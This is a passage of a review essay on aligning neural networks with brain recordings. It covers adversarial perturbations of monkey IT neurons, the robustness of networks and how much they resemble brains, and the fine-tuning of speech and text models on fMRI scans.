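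The strongest adversarial attacks need a network's weights. Nobody has the weights of a monkey's brain, and random changes to a picture are very unlikely to hit on the most damaging one. Guo and colleagues therefore built a model of 21 recording sites in one monkey's IT and improved it in a loop:

1. Start with a network that has had adversarial training, and add a readout for each site.
2. For each site, use the model to find the small change to a picture that should raise or lower its firing most.
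3. Show the monkey the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each, and count the spikes.
4. Retrain the model on the results, and repeat the next day with new pictures.

For each site, they defined its sensitivity as the largest change in response that they could produce with a perturbation δ no larger than ε:

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, for ‖δ‖ < ε.

They averaged this over many pictures and divided the average by the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean pictures. The result has no units, so they could compare a neuron's spikes with a network's activations, which have an arbitrary scale.

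The size of a perturbation here is its L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives a size of √3, or about 1.73. A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over a standard picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about two thirds of a grey level. At this size, 50 people who tried to tell the altered pictures from the originals were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

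IT sites responded even to these changes. They were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, consistent with the usual view that brains are more robust, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between IT and those two networks may be larger, because Guo and colleagues knew the networks' weights when attacking them but had only an imperfect model of the monkey. As that model improved between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times.

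The perturbations could even reverse a site's apparent preference. One site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs. A hardly visible change of size 2.5 to a picture of a dog made the site respond as strongly as to its preferred pictures. Across 17 sites, the change needed to achieve this averaged size 4. With changes of size 10, pictures from the least preferred categories drove the sites to about 310 spikes a second on average, compared with 216 for the most preferred categories.

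Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for how this could be true when primates seem so hard to fool. The first is that primates may be easier to fool than we think, and nobody has searched for the right perturbations. Earlier experiments did change the choices of monkeys and people, but they used perturbations above 20 in the same units, large enough that pasting in a picture of the other object would also work. The second is that some error correction may take place across the population of IT neurons or in the areas that read its output.

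Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. Robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, because the system's robustness depends on how later stages combine the neurons' activity. If changing one neuron's preference from gauges to dogs doesn't make the monkey see a dog, the monkey's recognition of dogs can't depend on a few such neurons.

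Simple arithmetic supports this. If a decision depends on the average response of 100 sites, a perturbation that shifts one site by a standard deviation and no others shifts the average by only a hundredth of that. To change the decision, an attacker would need one perturbation that pushed most of the sites in the same harmful direction. Guo and colleagues designed each perturbation for a single site, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a perturbation exists.

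Individual IT neurons are no more robust than the units of adversarially trained networks, so training single units to behave like single neurons would probably not make a network more robust than adversarial training does. Any further robustness would have to come from patterns of activity across the population, and Lonnqvist and colleagues warn that recordings of a few neurons may capture little of this. Similarity measures such as CKA compare whole populations, but if the recordings contain only responses to ordinary pictures, they constrain how differently a network represents a dog and a car without directly constraining how differently it represents a dog and the same dog with slightly altered pixels. Recordings like those from Guo and colleagues' loop would supply that information.

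### Do more robust networks resemble the brain more?

Researchers can also study the question by collecting existing networks and checking whether the robust ones are also the most brain-like. This is much cheaper than making new recordings, but the evidence is correlational. The networks also differ in architecture, size and training data, any of which might affect both robustness and brain-likeness.

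A similar correlation, between networks' accuracy and how well they predict IT, has already misled people. In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that classified objects better also predicted IT better, and for some years progress in computer vision seemed likely to produce better models of the brain as a by-product. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that as networks reached and passed human accuracy, they became worse at predicting IT's responses to natural pictures. One possible reason is that they had begun to rely on visual features that primates don't use.

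Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found much the same with a measure designed to ignore everything irrelevant to the task. For each observer, which can be a monkey or a network, they find the direction in its activity that best separates two categories, such as cars and planes. A picture's position along this direction shows how strongly the activity favours one category over the other. They then take the pictures in one category and correlate their positions between two observers. If one monkey's neurons place a certain car close to the border with planes, a high correlation means that the other monkey's neurons tend to do so too. Correlating within a category avoids the weakness of CKA in the example above, because two observers get no credit for agreeing that cars differ from planes.

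They also correct for noise by splitting each observer's neurons or units into two halves and dividing the correlation between observers by the correlation between halves of the same observer. If the first correlation is 0.4 and the second is 0.8, the corrected value is 0.5.

The recordings covered 3,200 pictures in eight categories, with 100 neurons from V4 and IT in each of two monkeys. The networks were 43 standard ImageNet classifiers.

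| Comparison | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Monkey with monkey, V4 and IT together | 0.57 |
| Monkey with monkey, V4 only | 0.63 |
| Monkey with monkey, IT only | 0.41 |
| Network with monkey, V4 and IT together (average) | 0.29 |

The more accurate a network was on ImageNet, the less it resembled the monkeys, with a correlation of −0.70. Adversarially trained networks resembled one another closely, but they resembled the monkeys even less than ordinary networks did. Adversarial training seems to push different networks towards a shared solution that, by this measure, differs from the monkeys'. Training on much larger collections of pictures didn't bring networks closer to the monkeys either.

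Two monkeys are too few to show how much monkeys normally differ. The study also took every network's activity from the layer just before its output, and an earlier layer might have matched V4 or IT better. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain the result for robust networks, though. Guo and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training moved the best match with IT deeper into the network, so a late layer should, if anything, have favoured the robust ones.

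On other measures, adversarially robust networks match the brain better. Guo and colleagues screened networks for a starting model of IT using three criteria, including CKA and a linear readout, and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored best on all three. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared a large set of networks and found that robustness to adversarial attack was the only measure of generalization that predicted how well a network matched neural responses to naturalistic pictures. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) translated people's fMRI responses into the representation of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to identify which picture each person had seen. The identification was more accurate with adversarially trained versions of CLIP.

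These results can be compatible. A network that ignores tiny changes to pixels could be easier to relate to brain activity overall and still have different borderline cases between cars and planes than a monkey does. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise found only a weak overall relationship between models' human-likeness and their robustness, with some tests of human-likeness predicting robustness much better than others. Calling a network "brain-like" is therefore not very informative without naming the measure.

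### Robust networks and human categories

Agreement with human behaviour is a more direct test, but ordinary pictures are poorly suited to it because good classifiers and people mostly label them correctly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore created pictures that robust networks disagree about. They took four highly robust ImageNet classifiers, two at a time, and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. They made 1,008 such pictures from eight categories. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

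When people judged pictures designed to make a given network disagree with another, they agreed with that network 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants predicted each person's answer about 85 to 87 percent of the time, so the pictures weren't meaningless to people. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the networks matched their answer only about 50 percent of the time.

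The method does not guarantee such a result, even though the two networks always disagree and on average only one can be right. One of the four could have agreed with people consistently while its rivals were wrong. In a simulation where one network's predictions determined people's choices, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 percent on the pictures designed against it.

The networks did better on pictures designed to make other networks disagree, where their answers matched people's 65 to 72 percent of the time. The researchers also tested 17 robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures.

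| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with a person | 67.3% |
| One of the 17 networks with another | 67.2% |

This is the fairer comparison, because nobody has yet designed pictures to exploit a particular person's weaknesses. It suggests that the networks share something with human vision but resemble people less than people resemble one another. Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not reliably resemble people more closely.

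The likely reason is that adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for all pictures within a tiny distance of a training photograph, but gives no direct guidance about pictures further away. People's categories extend far beyond that distance. For example, an odd, half-melted animal still looks more like a lion than a car. Whatever makes people agree about such pictures is a prior in the strict sense, and brain data would have to supply it to add anything to adversarial training. Reznik and colleagues did not test any networks trained on neural recordings, and the IT-aligned networks would be good candidates for the same experiment.

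### How flexible fitting can favour the wrong model

Most comparisons of networks with brains or human judgements use a fitted readout, so the score measures the network and readout together.

Suppose one network organizes objects as people do, and scores 0.80 without any fitting and 0.85 with it. A second network organizes them quite differently and scores only 0.30 without fitting, but it has thousands of varied features. Fitting can strengthen the useful features, suppress the rest and raise the score to 0.87. Someone who saw only the final scores would choose the second network, although fitting supplied most of its resemblance to people. Testing on new data doesn't solve this, because the fitted weights may also work well on new pictures of the same kind.

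*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested how often comparing networks with human judgements picks the wrong network. It used one network to simulate the judgements, fitted every candidate network to them, and checked whether the network that generated them fit best. Often it did not, even with a lot of data. Han and colleagues had found the same problem, though less often, in this kind of test with simulated neurons.

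A comparison can also allow too little fitting. If every unit in the network had to match exactly one neuron, even two monkeys would fail the test, because their neurons don't correspond one to one. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes basing the amount of flexibility on the animals themselves. Researchers find the kind of mapping that relates one animal's neurons to another's, then allow networks only that kind. The more adjustment a network needs beyond what a second monkey needs, the less it resembles a monkey's brain.

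*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) similarly distinguishes a tool for predicting neurons from a model of how the brain computes. Ordinary alignment scores may be enough for choosing a tool. But the paper argues that anyone claiming a network computes as the visual cortex does should also check whether the network's similarity to the brain varies across regions in the same pattern found between real brains.

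The problem is less severe for the IT alignment experiment, because CKA doesn't use a fitted readout and the test animals were new. It matters more for claims that robust networks are brain-like, since several of those depend on fitted mappings. Decision variable correlation also fits a direction for each observer, but the fit maximizes the separation between categories rather than the similarity between observers.

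### Learning from few examples

Besides robustness, perhaps the most valuable benefit a brain's prior might bring is learning a new category from a handful of examples, as people often can. The best-known evidence is from *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023). It compared many existing vision models and found a U-shaped relationship, in which the models with the most and least human-like representations learned better from few examples than those in between. Being human-like is therefore apparently not the only way to learn efficiently. The most human-like models also coped better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

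The U-shape suggests that adding a little brain data might not help, because a network that starts out very unlike a human could get worse before it gets better. However, Sucholutsky and Griffiths used people's similarity judgements rather than brain recordings, and such judgements are far cheaper to collect. They also compared models that were already trained, so some other property of the human-like models might explain why they learned quickly.

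A fairly simple experiment could test whether aligning a network with IT recordings helps it learn new objects faster. Researchers could give five pictures of an object that the monkeys never saw to each of four versions of CORnet-S: the original, one aligned with IT, one aligned with shuffled responses, and one aligned with people's similarity judgements. The IT-aligned version might not learn faster than the others, since the gains in robustness did not extend beyond the categories in the recordings.

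## Tuning speech and language models on human brain scans

For language, the recordings have to come from people, which usually means fMRI. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early text model, to predict fMRI and MEG recordings of people reading a book chapter. The paper proposed that this would bias the model towards the information that brains use. Most later experiments have used speech models. They show clearly that this training, now called brain-tuning, makes a model better at predicting brain activity, but it is less clear whether it also makes the model better at language for reasons specific to the brain.

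### From a story to an updated model

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tuned three speech models on brain scans of eight people who each listened to 27 podcast stories. The scans came to 6.4 hours and 11,543 images per person. The models were Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder, the half that processes sound, and each had about 90 million parameters. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT had been trained on 960 hours of audio without transcripts, and Whisper on 680,000 hours with transcripts.

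They tuned a separate copy of each model for each listener:

1. The program plays the model 16 seconds of a story. Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT turn every 20 milliseconds of sound into a token, a list of 768 numbers.
2. The program averages the tokens, and a linear readout converts the average into a predicted response for each of 30,000 to 50,000 voxels. Moussa and colleagues chose voxels that respond consistently when a person hears the same story again.
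3. The program adjusts both the readout and the model's Transformer layers to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the listener's scan.

The scans therefore change the speech model itself, and the researchers can then throw the readout away and test what is left.

### Delay and blur

To handle the fMRI signal's delay, typically four to six seconds for speech, researchers can let the readout use several earlier moments. In *BrainWavLM* (Vattikonda, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the predicted response of a voxel at time t is

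ŷ(t) = w₂ · x(t − 2) + w₄ · x(t − 4) + w₆ · x(t − 6) + w₈ · x(t − 8),

where x(t − 2) is the list of speech features from two seconds earlier and w₂ is the list of weights on them. A voxel that responds after five seconds gets most of its weight on x(t − 4) and x(t − 6). Moussa and colleagues used a similar filter covering ten seconds.

The blur is harder to deal with. The response to one word lasts for several seconds, and people say two or three words a second, so one image mixes the responses to perhaps 20 words. When the readout averages the tokens, the error also changes all of them in the same direction, whichever word caused it. The model can only learn which words matter by comparing many stretches of speech. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) still found that tuning on fMRI improved predictions of recordings from electrodes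 on the surface of the brain, which capture much faster changes.

### What improved in 2024

Moussa and colleagues measured brain alignment by fitting a new linear readout to each model and predicting responses to a story kept out of the tuning. They divided each voxel's correlation by its noise ceiling and averaged the results. In the late language regions, which process meaning, alignment rose by about 30 percent for Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT. It did not rise significantly there for Whisper, or for any model in primary auditory cortex, which processes sound.

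A speech model can predict activity in language regions just by tracking sounds, because sounds and meanings are correlated in speech. To test for this, the researchers predicted each model's features from simple properties of the audio, such as its frequencies and phonemes (the basic sounds of a language), subtracted the predictions, and measured alignment again. If alignment fell from 0.4 to 0.1, for example, the simple properties would account for 75 percent of it. After brain-tuning, the drop in language regions was smaller for all three models.

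They also tested the models on six tasks with new audio. Brain-tuning helped with recognizing speech, phonemes and single words, with identifying the action in a spoken command, and with classifying sentences by phonetic type. It made little difference to recognizing emotions, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

The task results are weak evidence for Moussa and colleagues' conclusion that the models' understanding of meaning improved. The biggest gains were in detecting which phonemes a clip contains and in telling apart three types of sentence that linguists designed to cover the sounds of English in different ways. Neither task obviously requires understanding meaning. Matching "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to setting an alarm comes closer, but earlier work they cite found that speech models do such tasks mainly by sound. The late layers of the tuned models provide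 better evidence. There, words with related meanings, such as "divine" and "god", moved closer together relative to words that sound alike, such as "divine" and "divide".

Whisper's results also complicate the explanation. It improved substantially on the tasks, although its overall alignment with language regions did not improve. Its encoder had plenty of room for gains, because it had often done little better than guessing before tuning, but these evidently didn't require getting better at predicting the brain.

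### What the controls rule out

Moussa and colleagues repeated the training with other targets in place of the correct scans.

| Training target | Result | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scans assigned to the wrong parts of the stories | Worse than the original model at predicting brains, and harmful on tasks | Any fMRI data would help |
| Hidden parts of the same audio, without scans | About the same as the original on tasks | Hearing the stories was enough |
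| Features of a larger speech model (Whisper Medium) | Worse than the original at predicting brains; equal or better on tasks | Any rich description of the speech would help |
| Features of a text model (GPT-2 or Llama 2) | Better than the original on phonemes and sentence type | Information about the text would help |

Tuning on scrambled scans did harm, so the gain depends on matching each scan to what the person heard. This result is clearer than in some of the vision experiments, where shuffled recordings produced much of the benefit. The second control rules out extra exposure to the audio as the cause, and the third shows that copying a bigger speech model is not enough.

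On the two tasks where brain-tuning helped most, tuning Wav2vec2.0 on features from the text model Llama 2 worked slightly better than tuning it on brain scans. Moussa and colleagues take this as a sign that these tasks benefit from knowledge of meaning, and that brain-tuning supplied some. That may be right, but a language model can also supply that knowledge, without brain scans. The task gains therefore give little reason to think that the speech model acquired a prior that only brains have.

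### Pooling listeners

The 2024 method produced a separate model for each listener. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, instead tuned a single model on brain scans from three people who each heard about 16 hours of stories. They mapped the three brains onto a common surface so that one readout could work for all of them. For each stretch of speech, they updated the model on each person's response in turn.

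To avoid changing too much with so little data, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

W + BA.

If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, B is 768 by 8 and A is 8 by 768, so training changes 12,288 numbers, about 2 percent as many as W has. Neither larger corrections nor retraining the whole model worked better.

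Tuning on pooled scans from three people raised brain alignment by up to 50 percent. For people whose scans weren't used in tuning, the pooled model matched the original model's best result with about a fifth of the usual data. A model tuned on one person needed about twice as much data as the pooled model. The pooled model also predicted the brain responses of 16 new people listening to a new story nearly as well as a model tuned on those 16 people, so what it learned was not specific to the three people it was tuned on.

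The task results were less impressive. Moussa and Toneva tested only phonemes and sentence type, the two tasks that had gained most in 2024. The model tuned on scans never did worse than the original and improved with more data, but it ended up level with a model tuned on Llama 2's features. Tuning on those features also improved brain alignment, though always by less than tuning on scans did.

Vattikonda and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and Columbia University, got a similar result with another speech model, WavLM, and scans of three people who had each heard 18 to 20 hours of stories. Brain-tuning improved predictions across the cortex by 12.5 percent on average. Tuning WavLM instead on features from a 33-billion-parameter version of LLaMA improved them by 11.1 percent. Word meanings were about equally easy to read out of the two tuned models at the layer that produced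 the predictions.

The bias a model gains from tuning also depends partly on which voxels the training includes. Vattikonda and colleagues found that predictions got worse in parts of auditory cortex, which supplied at most 2,700 of the 81,000 to 95,000 voxels and so had little influence on the loss. When they tuned only on auditory cortex, the average gain there rose from 4 to 5.5 percent, while the gain elsewhere fell from 13 to 11 percent.

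### Changes from layer to layer

In the original speech models, the upper-middle layers predict activity in language regions best, and the last layers do about as poorly as the first. *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) found that after brain-tuning, the last layers predict this activity best. Phonemes and sentence type became easiest to decode from the late layers, while basic acoustic features remained strongest in the early ones. Recognition of single words did not improve, although it had in the 2024 results.

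Moussa and Toneva describe this order, from sound to meaning, as more like the brain's. They are right, but the training error enters the model at its last layer, so we would expect that layer to become good at predicting language regions. Brain-tuning may partly be moving information the model already had to a place where the readout can use it.

### Predicting new listeners with RABBiT

RABBiT, which Moussa and Toneva (2026) describe in *RABBiT*, combines a brain-tuned Wav2vec2.0 with a readout designed for new people. It learned from six people who watched the television series *Friends* for about 39 hours each, although the model received only the soundtrack. For each of 30 brain regions, a small Transformer learns which moments of the speech matter and summarizes them as a list of numbers z. The predicted response of person s is then

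ŷₛ = π(z)Φ + ρ(z)Δₛ.

Φ contains 100 patterns of activity that everyone shares, and Δₛ contains 15 that capture how person s differs. The functions π and ρ determine how strongly each pattern appears at a given moment. For someone it wasn't trained on, RABBiT replaces Δₛ with the average over the six people in its training data.

Moussa and Toneva compared these predictions with the average responses of 324 new listeners, counting each story's audience separately. RABBiT's correlation was higher than that of TRIBE v2, Meta's much larger model, by about 0.10 for one story and 0.12 for a section of an audiobook. Its advantage was mainly in auditory and temporal regions. The two models were about equal in frontal language regions, and TRIBE v2 was better in one region at the back of the brain. TRIBE v2 ran without video, one of its three usual inputs.

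RABBiT can adapt to an individual by adjusting only ρ, which consists of about 115,000 numbers. The researchers compared this with fitting a separate linear readout for every voxel, using data from 19 people who heard a 56-minute story. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to RABBiT's prediction without any data from that person.

| Model | 5 minutes of scans | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
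|---|---|---|---|---|
| RABBiT | +21% | +31% | +48% | +56% |
| Linear readout, brain-tuned Wav2vec2.0 | −17% | +2% | +28% | +49% |
| Linear readout, Wav2vec2.0 tuned on Llama 2 | −20% | −3% | +16% | +31% |
| Linear readout, original Wav2vec2.0, last layer | −30% | −9% | +6% | +26% |
| Linear readout, original Wav2vec2.0, layer 8 | −9% | +4% | +30% | +47% |

RABBiT's advantage is largest when there is little scan data, which is when a good prior should help most. But the predictions still capture little of an individual scan. On a second story, with ten minutes of data, RABBiT reached a correlation of 0.114 in left-hemisphere language regions, compared with 0.094 for a linear readout from the brain-tuned model.

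The last row of the table shows that layer 8 of the original Wav2vec2.0, with no brain-tuning, did about as well as the brain-tuned model at every duration. This fits the suspicion that brain-tuning partly moves existing information to the last layer. In another of Moussa and Toneva's tests, RABBiT kept only about 60 percent of its accuracy without brain-tuning. But that version took its features from the untuned model's output, so some of the loss may come from using a poor layer. The gains in the 2025 study are harder to explain this way, because Moussa and Toneva averaged them over the upper-middle layers.

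More data did not always help. Adding 63 hours of scans from six people listening to podcast stories lowered the average correlation on new stories from 0.117 to 0.108, perhaps because the model could not account for differences between the two datasets. Moussa and Toneva did not test RABBiT on any speech task.

### Letters mistaken for sounds

In her 2026 essay on model organisms, Toneva gives an example of how good predictions can mislead. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in auditory cortex because words with more letters usually have more phonemes. "Cat" has three of each, while "elephant" has eight letters and seven phonemes. The text model represents the length of the written word, and a linear readout can use that to predict how auditory cortex responds to the word's sounds.

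Toneva's group tested this explanation by finding and disrupting a text model's representation of word length, after which the model could no longer predict activity in auditory cortex. The experiment is convincing because it changed the suspected cause instead of adding another correlation. But the researchers knew what to look for only because auditory cortex is fairly well understood, and Toneva warns that similar coincidences will be harder to catch in regions where nobody knows what the neurons represent.

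The same coincidence could affect training. A text model tuned on scans of auditory cortex might reduce its error most easily by representing word length more strongly, which would raise its brain score without making it process speech as a brain does. Toneva reports that brain-tuned models use features beyond word length, including some that researchers have not yet identified. She hopes to identify these and then look for them in the brain.

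### Text models and moral judgement

There is less evidence for text models. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) compared versions of language models trained to lose, keep or increase their brain alignment, meaning how well they predict brain activity. On tests of linguistic ability, the versions that kept their alignment beat those that lost it, and in every setting the versions that increased it beat those that kept it.

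This order is consistent with brain alignment helping with language. But language models predict brain activity partly because they represent grammar and meaning, so training that destroys this ability probably damages those representations too. The third version's better performance is more relevant, though the version it outperformed had also been modified. To show a practical benefit, the third version would have to outperform both the original model and one tuned on another model's features.

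Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, tried to transfer human moral judgement, which is closer to what AI safety researchers want. They fine-tuned three text models (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) on fMRI scans of people making moral judgements, on ETHICS (a benchmark of moral questions), or on both. Larger models generally did better on the benchmark and at predicting the scans, but fine-tuning did not significantly improve the predictions. Fine-tuning on such scans therefore doesn't reliably make a model more brain-like, and the experiment leaves open whether a model that predicted moral brain activity better would judge more as people do.

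Researchers have also begun to study multilingual tasks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites one such project, *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*. The speech experiments used only English, and their tasks didn't measure general reasoning, such as solving a maths problem in several steps.

### Larger and newer models

None of these experiments shows a task gain in a speech model of the size or generation that companies now use, and the trend with size is discouraging. When Moussa and colleagues tuned larger models on the same amount of brain data, the gains on tasks shrank. Brain-tuning brought a 90-million-parameter HuBERT close to an ordinary HuBERT with 320 million parameters, both on tasks and at predicting activity in language regions, so using a bigger model would have achieved roughly the same thing. In RABBiT, replacing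 Wav2vec2.0 with a speech model more than three times as large made almost no difference to how well it predicted brain activity.

The comparison with Llama 2 suggests why the gains might disappear. If a small speech model mostly learns aspects of meaning from the scans that a language model already represents, a system that combines speech with a strong language model has less to learn from them. It may still learn something, because the scans were more useful than language-model features for predicting brain activity. Larger models might also need more data, and in the smaller ones the gains grew with the hours of scans. Toneva notes that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides. Researchers would then have to combine datasets, which lowered RABBiT's accuracy.
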